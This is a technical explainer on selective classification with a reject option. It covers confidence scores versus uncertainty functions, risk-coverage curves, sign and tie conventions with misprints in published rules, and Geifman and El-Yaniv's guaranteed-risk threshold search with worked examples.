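# Confidence scores and uncertainty functions for detecting a classifier's errors

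## How a classifier can decline to answer

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as labelling a photograph "ape" or "bear". Engineers usually build one with machine learning, by fitting it to examples that people have labelled with the correct class. The classifier gives an answer for every input, even when that answer is little better than a guess. Selective classification, often called classification with a reject option, lets it abstain. Each prediction comes with a number that indicates how far to trust it. This number is either a confidence score, which should be high when the prediction is right, or an uncertainty function, which should be high when the prediction is wrong. If the confidence falls below a threshold, or the uncertainty rises above one, the system withholds the prediction and often passes the case to a person.

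### From logits to a confidence score

In a neural network the earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the last layer computes one weighted sum of those features for each class. These sums are the logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$ for $K$ classes. They can be any real numbers, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

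$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 4, 1 and 0, softmax exponentiates them to get 54.6, 2.7 and 1, then divides each by their sum to get 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest value, 0.936, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) treat MSP as the canonical baseline for predicting a classifier's failures.

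Nothing in the softmax formula makes a score of 0.936 a 94% chance of being right. Softmax outputs are positive and sum to 1 whatever the input. They also depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 100 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier for apes and bears that is given a picture of a house number. Its two probabilities still sum to 1, and if the picture happens to share some features with the apes in the training set, the score for "ape" may well be 0.99. An ordinary photograph of a bear can get a high score for "ape" in the same way. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, acknowledge that some authors object to treating softmax outputs as probabilities, but their own method only needs the scores to rank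 right predictions above wrong ones.

Shin and Kim give a geometric explanation for part of the problem. The MSP compresses a long feature vector into one number, so at any given input, a small step changes it along only one direction in feature space. ViT-B/16, a widely used image network, has 768 features, and small steps in the other 767 directions leave its MSP unchanged to a first approximation. Two images with different features can therefore receive the same confidence even though the network classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly. The argument is local because the sensitive direction varies from input to input, and Shin and Kim concede that it cannot show which of the other directions carry useful information. In practice, a system that automatically accepts confident predictions will also accept confident errors without flagging them.

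### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv define a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is a selection function that outputs 1 or 0 for each input $x$. The system predicts $f(x)$ if $g(x) = 1$ and abstains, answering "don't know", if $g(x) = 0$.

In practice, $g$ nearly always compares a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ with a threshold $\theta$ and equals 1 when $\kappa(x) \geq \theta$. Abstaining keeps some errors from reaching the user but doesn't change any of the classifier's predictions.

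Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs:

$$\phi(f,g) = E[g(x)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(f,g)}$$

Here $y$ is the true class and $\ell$ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions. The expectations are over the distribution that produces the inputs, which is not known exactly, so researchers estimate both quantities from a labelled test set. When the threshold is so high that the system accepts nothing, the denominator of selective risk is zero. Recording the risk as zero would make a system that never answers look perfect. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, leaves the value undefined.

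The table lists ten example predictions in order of confidence, with the coverage and selective risk that result from setting the threshold at each one.

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
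| 0.80 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 1/7 = 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 2/9 = 22% |
| 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

Without a threshold, the classifier is wrong on three of the ten predictions. A threshold of 0.70 accepts the top seven (70% coverage), of which one is wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to about 14% of accepted predictions. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, sort the outcomes of such systems into four groups. Here, six predictions are right and accepted, one is wrong and accepted, two are wrong and rejected, and one, at 0.58, is right and rejected. The drawback of the threshold is that somebody now has to deal with this last case, which the classifier had got right.

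Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves gives the risk-coverage curve. As the system answers less, the risk in this example falls unevenly to 14%, then rises again because the error at 0.95 makes up a growing share of the predictions that remain. The risk reaches zero only at 20% coverage. The steps are coarse because there are only ten predictions, but large test sets can contain confident errors too. A score that ranked all three errors lowest would reach zero risk at 70% coverage, while rejecting predictions at random would leave the risk at 30% on average at any coverage.

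### From character readers to deep networks

The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, treated the reading of worn or noisy print as a problem in statistical decision theory. Among other things, Chow looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. As El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) recount in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, Chow assumed complete knowledge of the underlying probabilities. Under that assumption, the best achievable risk cannot fall as coverage grows, and the bump in the ten-prediction curve could not occur, but real classifiers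 have to work with estimates.

Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed a contest in which more than 25 organisations submitted answers for 58,646 handprinted digits. Most entrants also supplied a confidence between 0 and 1 for every digit, and the answers with the lowest confidence were rejected first. The curves of error rate against rejection rate had strikingly similar shapes, although the systems used very different algorithms. Rejecting more answers brought diminishing returns, because as the error rate among the remaining answers fell, the next answer rejected was less likely to be wrong.

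Geist also classified 10,000 of the digits by eye. Rejecting the 1.22% that looked ambiguous cut the error rate from 1.57% to 0.35%, less than a quarter of the best machine's error rate when it rejected the same share. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 1.57% counts every digit that Geist rejected as an error. One contestant deliberately exploited the same effect. Its rejections looked unusually efficient because 90% of the answers it rejected were ones it had made wrong on purpose, by submitting a character that the rules did not allow. A steep drop in the error rate as rejections increase can therefore come from a worse classifier as well as from a better confidence score.

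De Stefano, Tortorella, Cordella and Vento (1995) soon applied the same approach to neural networks in *A Method for Improving Classification Reliability of Multi-layer Perceptrons*. They proposed measures of how reliable a network's answer is and a way to choose the threshold. The user supplies a function that rates any combination of correct answers, errors and rejections, and the best threshold maximizes this function. The method does not change the trained network, and the group tested it on about 300,000 handprinted and machine-printed characters.

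El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage, asking which combinations any learning method could reach. Earlier work had mostly added a rejection mechanism to one type of classifier or another. They analyzed the noise-free case, in which one of the learner's candidate rules is exactly right. The learner can then keep every candidate that fits the training data and answer only where all of them agree. Since the true rule is among them, an accepted answer is never wrong, and El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy with zero risk has higher coverage. This optimal strategy does not threshold a score. However, with infinitely many candidates, even if they are only straight-line boundaries, some input distributions force a zero-risk learner to reject everything.

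They also argued that the whole curve is more useful than any single way of weighing errors against abstentions, because users have different requirements. A hospital whose staff can review three cases in ten would fix coverage at 70% and look for the lowest risk at that coverage. Another might cap the risk and look for the most coverage. In the ten-prediction example, a cap of 15% allows 70% coverage, but a cap of 10% allows only 20% because of the one error at 0.95. Users can also assign a penalty to each rejection, though critics point out that in many applications nobody can say how large the penalty should be.

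Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the framework to deep networks in 2017 by thresholding a score, and the definitions have since been used beyond images. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses the same pair $(f, g)$ and the same definitions of coverage and selective risk to test uncertainty estimates for language models.

### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

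A classifier may abstain because its prediction is probably wrong or because the input is far from its training examples. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the first ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises when the classifier has not captured the relation between inputs and classes. The classes may overlap because the data lack a feature that would separate them, or the model may be too simple, as when it can only draw a straight line between classes that need a curve. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. A novel input may come from a broken sensor, for instance, or from an adversary trying to mislead the classifier.

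The choice of score depends on whether the aim is to detect ambiguity or novelty. Ambiguity concerns the probability of each class given the input, which an ordinary neural classifier is trained to estimate. Novelty concerns how common such inputs are, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that most classifiers of this type carry no information about that. A separate filter can provide it by comparing each input with the training set before the classifier runs. But the filter doesn't use the classifier's prediction, so it is poorly suited to catching a mistake on an input that looks ordinary.

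Jaeger and colleagues use images of apes and bears to show that a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Some of their images show apes of breeds that were absent from the training set, which the classifier may well still correctly label "ape". It may also label a bear of a familiar kind as an ape. Unfamiliarity guarantees an error only when the input belongs to none of the classes, as with a meerkat or the house number, because no available answer is right. Much research on "out-of-distribution detection" is presented as a way to catch a classifier's failures, but it tests whether a score picks out unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues object that a score does better on such a test if it accepts familiar images that the classifier got wrong. They add that whether something like a new breed of ape counts as an outlier is largely a matter of opinion.

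Measurements by Shin and Kim suggest that the objection matters in practice. They used the Mahalanobis distance to rank the predictions of ViT-B/16, an image classifier, on 77 test sets of corrupted or unusual images. This distance, a score from the out-of-distribution literature, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. On average, it ranked a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen error only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The MSP did so 85% of the time. The result depends heavily on the network, however. On ConvNeXt-B, another image classifier, the figures were 81% for the distance and 85% for the MSP.

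## The difference between a confidence score and an uncertainty function

A larger Mahalanobis distance suggests that the classifier is more likely to be wrong, whereas a larger MSP suggests that it is less likely to be, so anyone who compares the two has to reverse the direction of one first.

A confidence score is a real-valued function $\kappa$ for which $\kappa(x)$ should be high when the prediction on $x$ is correct, and an uncertainty function is a real-valued function $u$ for which $u(x)$ should be high when the prediction is wrong. Both definitions depend on what the number is for, not how well it works, so a confidence score that ranks predictions badly is still a confidence score. Jaeger and colleagues likewise count as a confidence score any function whose output is meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal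 strategies for reject option classifiers*, use an uncertainty score instead, which they describe informally as a real-valued summary of an input that is predictive of the classifier's error. Neither a confidence score nor an uncertainty function has to be a probability or lie between 0 and 1.

### Why reversing a score leaves the accepted predictions unchanged

Let $h$ be a strictly decreasing function, so that $a < b$ always implies $h(a) > h(b)$, and define $u(x) = h(\kappa(x))$. Then for every input $x$ and every threshold $\theta$,

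$$\kappa(x) \geq \theta \iff u(x) \leq h(\theta).$$

The proof has three cases. If $\kappa(x) > \theta$, then $u(x) < h(\theta)$, because $h$ is strictly decreasing. If $\kappa(x) = \theta$, then $u(x) = h(\theta)$. If $\kappa(x) < \theta$, then $u(x) > h(\theta)$. Accepting inputs with confidence of at least $\theta$ is therefore the same as accepting inputs with uncertainty of at most $h(\theta)$.

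Coverage and selective risk depend on the score only through the set of accepted inputs, so they do not change either. Every threshold on the risk-coverage curve has a counterpart under $h$, so the two curves are identical.

In the ten-prediction example, a confidence threshold of 0.70 accepted seven predictions, one of them wrong. Several decreasing functions give the same result:

| Uncertainty function | Rule equivalent to $\kappa(x) \geq 0.70$ | Last accepted prediction | First rejected prediction |
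|---|---|---|---|
| $-\kappa(x)$ | $u(x) \leq -0.70$ | −0.74 | −0.66 |
| $1 - \kappa(x)$ | $u(x) \leq 0.30$ | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| $-\ln \kappa(x)$ | $u(x) \leq 0.357$ | 0.301 | 0.416 |

When the score is reversed, the inequality has to be reversed too. A programmer who switches to $1 - \kappa(x)$ but still accepts every prediction scoring at or above the threshold of 0.30 will accept the three least confident predictions. Two of those are wrong, so the selective risk is 67% instead of 14%.

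Franc and colleagues remark in a footnote that some works use a confidence score, which is "inverse" to their uncertainty score. "Inverse" here has to mean that the order of the scores is reversed. Taking the reciprocal, $1/\kappa(x)$, also reverses the order if every score is positive, but not if some scores are negative and others are positive. For example, the scores −2, −1 and 1 have the reciprocals −0.5, −1 and 1, so the highest score stays the highest and the other two swap places. Logits can be negative, so someone could make this mistake in practice.

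By the same argument, applying a strictly increasing function to a confidence score does not change how it ranks predictions. Calibration adjusts scores so that, for example, 80% of the predictions given a score of 80% are correct. Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, that if this adjustment is an increasing function of the score, it cannot correct a case in which an error outranks a correct prediction.

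### Two words for one ranking

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) treats uncertainty as negative confidence and uses the two terms interchangeably. Its algorithms return a confidence score $\kappa$. Using the terms interchangeably is harmless here because the paper separates ranking the predictions from calibrating the scores, and concentrates on the ranking. An optimal $\kappa$ satisfies $\kappa(x_1) \leq \kappa(x_2)$ exactly when the probability of error at $x_1$ is at least as high as at $x_2$, so it is a strictly decreasing function of the true probability of error, which is an uncertainty function.

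Franc and colleagues make the same translation without comment. They describe Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method as choosing a threshold for a known uncertainty measure, although that method uses a confidence score.

Geifman and El-Yaniv had already needed to reverse the sign of a score in 2017. One of the two scores they tested used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times on the same input while randomly switching off some units in its last fully connected layer. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the output for the most probable class, since an output that varies a lot between runs suggests an unreliable prediction, and used minus this variance as the confidence score.

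The minus sign causes a small formal problem. Geifman and El-Yaniv define $\kappa$ as non-negative and consider only thresholds above zero, but minus a variance is never above zero, so their rule, read literally, would reject every input. Adding a constant solves this. For example, $1$ minus the variance ranks the inputs identically and is positive, because the outputs lie between 0 and 1. The constant does not affect their experiments, since a risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores.

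### What the reversal does change

The threshold's value changes, as the table of decreasing functions shows. A threshold of 0.70 tuned for the MSP is meaningless for minus the MSP and far too lenient for one minus the MSP. The score may also lose its interpretation as a probability. If $\kappa(x)$ is a well-calibrated probability of being right, then $1 - \kappa(x)$ is the probability of being wrong, but $-\kappa(x)$ and $-\ln \kappa(x)$ are not probabilities, even though they give the same ranking.

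Whether a score measures confidence or uncertainty, the acceptance rule must specify what happens when the score equals the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) accept a prediction whose confidence is at or above the threshold, but Geifman and colleagues (2018) accept only those strictly above it. Reversing the score turns $\geq$ into $\leq$ and $>$ into $<$. Switching between strict and non-strict inequalities during this conversion changes whether predictions exactly at the threshold are accepted.

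With ten distinct scores, this difference moves the curve by one prediction. Thresholds at each score give coverages of 10% to 100% under the 2017 rule and 0% to 90% under the 2018 rule. The 2018 paper averages the selective risk over exactly these thresholds, so its printed rule would include one threshold that accepts nothing, where the risk is undefined. Its formula for the best possible average also includes full coverage, which only the non-strict rule reaches. The strict inequality sign is probably a mistake, and it doesn't change the ranking.

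Ties matter more when many predictions share a score. Suppose six of ten predictions score above 0.80 and are all correct, and the other four score exactly 0.80 and include one error. With a threshold of 0.80, accepting ties gives 100% coverage and 10% risk, while rejecting them gives 60% coverage and no risk. No threshold gives coverage between 60% and 100%.

Franc and colleagues fill this gap by accepting some inputs at random. Their selection function gives the probability of accepting an input, which can be any value between 0 and 1. To reach a risk of 5% in this example, the system would accept each tied prediction with probability 0.375. On average it would then accept 7.5 predictions, including 0.375 wrong ones, and coverage would rise to 75%. Randomization is unnecessary when the scores vary continuously, because exact ties then practically never occur.

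Ties also affect evaluation. Franc and colleagues compute the curve with tied inputs in the order they appear in the data. In the example, the risk at 70% coverage is therefore 14% if the error comes first among the four tied inputs, and zero if it comes last. Geifman and colleagues avoid the issue in their definition by assuming that all scores differ.

Rounding on a computer can create ties between scores that differ mathematically. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have no value between about 0.99999994 and 1, so two predictions with softmax error probabilities of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-12}$ both receive an MSP of exactly 1. Subtracting the rounded MSP from 1 then gives 0 for both. Adding up the probabilities of the other classes is mathematically equivalent to computing one minus the MSP, but it preserves the difference between the two predictions.

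Lastly, the event that counts as "positive" depends on the direction. Jaeger and colleagues count correct predictions as positives in their main definitions, although the name "failure detection" suggests that a positive is a failure. A true positive is then a correct prediction that the system accepts, and a false positive is an error that it accepts. They also give a version of average precision with errors as the positives, which has different values.

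Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, also treat correct predictions as positives. They propose an uncertainty function called Rel-U, which uses labelled examples of right and wrong predictions to learn which combinations of class probabilities tend to accompany errors. Their main measure is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. For ResNet-34, an image classifier with 95.4% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs, Rel-U achieves 14.1%. Per 10,000 predictions, such a network makes 460 errors, and the figures have very different meanings under the two conventions:

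| Positive event | Errors accepted | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction (the paper's convention) | 14.1% of 460, about 65 | 5% of 9,540, about 477 |
| Error | 5% of 460, about 23 | 14.1% of 9,540, about 1,345 |

A reader who assumes the wrong convention would expect almost three times as many unnecessary referrals to a person and about a third as many missed errors.

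### Conventions in published work

Researchers have not settled on one direction or one set of symbols. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) is another example. It proposes a method that gradually replaces the training labels with a running average of the network's own predictions. One use of the method is selective classification, for which Rabanser describes a network with an extra output for abstaining, in addition to its $C$ ordinary classes. The probability of this extra class is the score, so a high value is a reason to reject.

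| Work | Score | A high value suggests | Printed rule for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017 | $\kappa_f(x)$ | a correct prediction | $\kappa_f(x) \geq \theta$ |
| Geifman and colleagues, 2018 | $\kappa$ | a correct prediction | $\kappa > \theta$ |
| Jaeger and colleagues | $g(x)$ | a correct prediction | $g(x) \geq \tau$ |
| Franc and colleagues | $s(x)$ | an error | $s(x) \leq \theta$ |
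| Huang and colleagues, in Rabanser's notation | $f(x)_{C+1}$ | an error | $f(x)_{C+1} \leq \tau$ |
| Rabanser, general rule | $g(x, f)$ | an error | $g(x, f) \leq \tau$ |
| Dadalto and colleagues | $s(x)$ | an error | $s(x) > \gamma$ (a misprint) |

Papers use the same letters for different quantities, so the notation doesn't show whether a higher value means more confidence or more uncertainty. Geifman and El-Yaniv use $g$ for the selection function, where $g(x) = 1$ means that the system answers. Jaeger and colleagues use $g$ for the confidence score. Dadalto and colleagues use it for an error detector, where $g(x) = 1$ means that the prediction is probably wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv use $\kappa$ for confidence, but Franc and colleagues use it in one theorem for the probability of accepting a tied input.

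The names can also be misleading. In an appendix, Dadalto and colleagues describe computing "the confidence score" for Monte Carlo dropout as the Shannon entropy of the averaged output. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes, so it is an uncertainty function.

It is easy to mix up the two directions, as Rabanser's background chapter does. Its general rule accepts an input when $g(x, f)$ is at most $\tau$, which suits an uncertainty function. But the chapter defines $g$ for the softmax baseline as the largest softmax output, which is a confidence score, and does the same for the averaged outputs of several networks. With these definitions, the rule would accept the least confident predictions and reject the most confident ones. The intended direction is clear from the chapter's presentation of Chow's rule, in which the system answers if the largest class probability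 is at least the threshold. A programmer who copies the formulas has to add a minus sign to both definitions of $g$.

### Printed rules that point the wrong way

The rule for Rel-U contains a similar slip. Dadalto and colleagues want the uncertainty $s(x)$ to be low for correct predictions and high for errors, and they train it by minimizing an objective that rewards exactly this. But the detector they print is

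$$g(x) = \mathbb{1}[s(x) \leq \gamma],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $g(x) = 1$ marks the prediction as an error. As printed, the detector flags the predictions with low uncertainty. The formula is in Dadalto and colleagues' preprint and also in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2024, so the publication process did not catch it. Writing $s(x) > \gamma$ would correct it. So would keeping the inequality and letting $g(x) = 1$ mean "accept", as it does for Geifman and El-Yaniv.

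The reported results show that the experiments used the intended direction, accepting predictions with low uncertainty. When 95% of the correct predictions were accepted, only 14.1% of the errors were accepted too. A score that ranked predictions at random would have accepted 95% of the errors, and a useful uncertainty function with its direction reversed would have done worse, because it would accept the errors first. The mistake in the formula therefore doesn't affect the findings, but it could mislead someone who implements the method from the formula alone.

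Theorem 3 in the 2021 preprint by Franc and colleagues contains a misprint. The theorem gives a selection function with the highest coverage for a given limit on selective risk. The function compares the conditional risk $r(x)$, the expected loss of the classifier's prediction on the input $x$, with a threshold $\gamma$. The preprint gives the condition $r(x) < \gamma$ for both accepting with certainty and rejecting with certainty, so the formula contradicts itself.

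The preprint's theorem misprints a formula, but the argument doesn't rely on it. The paragraph below the theorem correctly describes acceptance below $\gamma$, rejection above it and a random choice at equality. The preprint's matching theorem for a fixed coverage also has the correct inequalities. In the version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023, Franc and colleagues give the rejection condition as $r(x) > \gamma$.

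Checking how often correct predictions have higher confidence than errors catches most sign mistakes in code. In the ten-prediction example, there are 21 possible pairs of a correct prediction and an error, and the correct prediction has the higher confidence in 15 of them, or 71%. Reversing the sign gives 29%. A result far below 50% on ordinary data is a reason to check the sign before concluding that the score is bad.

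### Where the equivalence stops

The argument for reversing a score holds only if the uncertainty function is a strictly decreasing function of the confidence score, which means that the two rank all inputs in exactly opposite orders, with the same ties. The dropout variance and its negative meet this condition, but the dropout variance and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) do not.

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared MSP and dropout variance on the same trained networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes, accepting the 60% of images with the highest MSP gave an error rate of 10%, while accepting the 60% with the lowest dropout variance gave more than 20%. If one ranking had been the exact reverse of the other, both scores would have accepted the same images and the error rates would have been equal. On the smaller CIFAR datasets, the two curves of error rate against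 the share of images accepted were nearly identical. This does not prove that the rankings matched, because a classifier can have the same error rate on two different sets of accepted images.

Even a routine adjustment of the MSP can break the equivalence. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax. Rabanser notes that it preserves the ordering of a model's predictions, which is true of the classes within a single input. It need not preserve the order of different inputs. Consider two images and a temperature of 2, which replaces each probability by its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1:

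| Image | Softmax outputs | MSP before | MSP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.510, 0.489, 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The adjustment moves image A above image B in the ranking. This can happen because the new MSP depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, which the old MSP does not show. With only two classes, all the remaining probability belongs to the one other class, so the order cannot change.

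Many quantities that researchers call uncertainty are designed to use this extra information. Entropy is one of them, which is why it can rank inputs differently from the MSP when there are more than two classes. Rel-U also depends on which classes are involved. It adds up the products of the probabilities for each pair of classes, weighting each product by a learned number $d$ that is larger for pairs the classifier tends to confuse. In the CIFAR-10 validation data that Dadalto and colleagues show, the classifier confused cats and dogs 56 times and never confused cats and ships.

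Suppose the classifier gives one image 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and another 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "ship". Both images have an MSP of 0.6 and the same entropy. Rel-U gives each an uncertainty of $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times d = 0.48d$, where $d$ depends on the pair of classes and is larger for cat and dog. Any function of the MSP would give both images the same value, so Rel-U is not just the MSP with its sign reversed.

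## Geifman and El-Yaniv: rank the predictions, then choose a threshold with a guarantee

Scores such as Rel-U and the MSP can rank the same images differently, so anyone who builds a selective classifier has to choose a score and then a threshold for it. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that the score rank the predictions. The user sets the highest error rate they will tolerate among accepted predictions, and an algorithm searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate within that limit.

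Geifman and El-Yaniv grant that penalties for errors and abstentions can be very useful, but only when someone can quantify them. Their example of a hard case is a self-driving car that can hand control back to the driver. An engineer would have to weigh a wrong decision by the autopilot against an unnecessary handover, which is itself dangerous if the driver has fallen asleep. A limit of one error per hundred accepted predictions is easier to state, and anyone with labelled data can check it by counting.

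The method also assumes nothing about the score, which could come from a softmax or even a random number generator. A poor score would reduce coverage, but the error limit would remain just as reliable. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't need to be calibrated first. The classifier can be any trained network, because the method uses only its predictions and scores on a fresh labelled sample. Geifman's slides, *Uncertainty and its Applications in Deep Neural Networks*, present the result as a generalization bound for deep networks, meaning a limit on their error on new data. Unlike many such bounds, it does not get weaker as the network gets larger.

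### The ranking an ideal score would give

For any two labelled examples $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, Geifman and El-Yaniv would like a score to satisfy

$$\kappa(x_1) \leq \kappa(x_2) \iff \ell(f(x_1), y_1) \geq \ell(f(x_2), y_2).$$

This condition requires predictions with equal losses to have equal scores. If every error has a loss of 1, the ideal score therefore takes only two values, one for correct predictions and one for errors. No function of the input can separate the two perfectly if the same input sometimes has different true classes, as an ambiguous handwritten digit does.

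Geifman and El-Yaniv don't expect a score to be ideal. Geifman's slides and the 2018 paper with Uziel replace the two losses with the two probabilities of error. A score can meet this weaker condition even when the classes overlap. The algorithm for choosing a threshold doesn't rely on either version of the condition.

### The search for a threshold, line by line

The algorithm is called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). It takes a classifier $f$, a confidence score $\kappa$, a sample of $m$ labelled items drawn independently from the population of interest, a target risk $r^*$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The aim is a selection function $g$ with

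$$\Pr\{R(f,g) > r^*\} < \delta,$$

where the probability is over the draw of the sample. Among the functions that achieve this, the best has the highest coverage. SGR searches as follows:

1. Sort the sample by confidence, so that item 1 has the lowest score and item $m$ the highest.
2. Set $z_{\min} = 1$ and $z_{\max} = m$.
3. Take the midpoint $z = \lceil (z_{\min} + z_{\max})/2 \rceil$ and use the score of item $z$ as the threshold. This accepts items $z$ to $m$.
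4. Count the errors among the accepted items and compute an upper bound $b$ on the true selective risk, allowing a failure probability of $\delta/k$, where $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$.
5. If $b < r^*$, set $z_{\max} = z$, so that the next threshold is lower and accepts more. Otherwise set $z_{\min} = z$, so that the next one is at least as high.
6. After $k$ rounds of steps 3 to 5, return the last threshold and its bound.

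The bound in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution. If $n$ items are above the threshold and $e$ of them are errors, $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}.$$

The left side is the probability of getting $e$ errors or fewer when the true error rate is $b$. It falls as $b$ rises, so if the true error rate were above the solution, the probability of getting $e$ errors or fewer would be below $\delta/k$. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson upper bound.

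Suppose the sample has 5,000 items and $\delta = 0.001$. Since $\log_2 5000$ is about 12.3, the search takes 13 steps, and each may fail with probability $0.001/13 \approx 0.000077$. The first step accepts the 2,500 most confident items. If a later step accepts 1,000 items and none is an error, the sum has a single term:

$$(1-b)^{1000} = \frac{0.001}{13}, \qquad b = 1 - \left(\frac{0.001}{13}\right)^{1/1000} \approx 0.0094.$$

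The true error rate is then at most about 0.94%, which just meets a target of 1%. With fewer than 943 accepted items, the bound would exceed 1% even if the classifier made no errors on them. Five errors among the 1,000, an observed rate of 0.5%, would raise the bound to 1.98%.

Simpler formulas give looser bounds. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) compared the binomial bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, for 200 labelled items, a 5% error limit and a total failure probability of 10%. If none of the accepted items is an error, the binomial bound needs 149 of them to guarantee the error limit, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 1,520, more than the whole sample.

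### The experiments of 2017

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on image classifiers that were standard at the time. They split each dataset's validation images in two, ran the search on one half and measured the result on the other. Each half had about 5,000 images for the two CIFAR datasets and 25,000 for ImageNet. They set $\delta = 0.001$ throughout and used only the MSP as the score because dropout variance had done much worse on ImageNet.

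| Dataset and network | Target | Coverage on test half | Error on test half | Printed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% | 1.97% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 15% | 67.5% | 13.27% | 14.98% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.48% | 10.00% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% | 10.00% |
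| ImageNet top-5, VGG-16 | 2% | 53.5% | 1.79% | 2.00% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% | 2.00% |

The last row is the headline result, a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage "with probability 99.9%". It is for ResNet-50, the stronger of the two networks, and uses top-5 error, which counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the five most probable. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 misclassifies about 6.5% of all images, and abstaining on roughly a fifth of the images removes most of the errors.

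Geifman and El-Yaniv also remark that their CIFAR-100 classifier, at 67% coverage, easily beat the best published error rate of 18.85%. The comparison is unfair because the published rate was for a classifier that labeled every image.

In all 38 combinations of network, task and target, the error on the test half stayed below the bound given in the paper. This is weak evidence for a failure probability of one in a thousand, because the combinations reuse the same images and the paper reports only one split of each dataset.

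The printed bounds are lower than the formula gives. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, SGR accepted 3,911 of its 5,000 images (78.22%), of which 31 (0.79%) were misclassified. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 13 steps, the binomial equation gives a bound of about 1.48%, not the printed 0.99%. If the true error rate were 0.99%, a sample of this size would contain 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time. The headline result has the same problem, since about 269 errors among 14,845 accepted images give a bound of roughly 2.27%. Geifman and El-Yaniv do not explain the difference. The method is still valid, but with correct bounds it would have met these targets only at lower coverage.

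### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem behind SGR limits the true risk to the computed bound $b$, not to the target. The bound can exceed the target because the algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, even if that threshold failed to meet the target. The excess is often tiny, since neighbouring thresholds differ by only one item by the end of the search. But if every step fails, a search over 5,000 items ends by accepting only the most confident one, and the bound is 99.99% even if that prediction is right.

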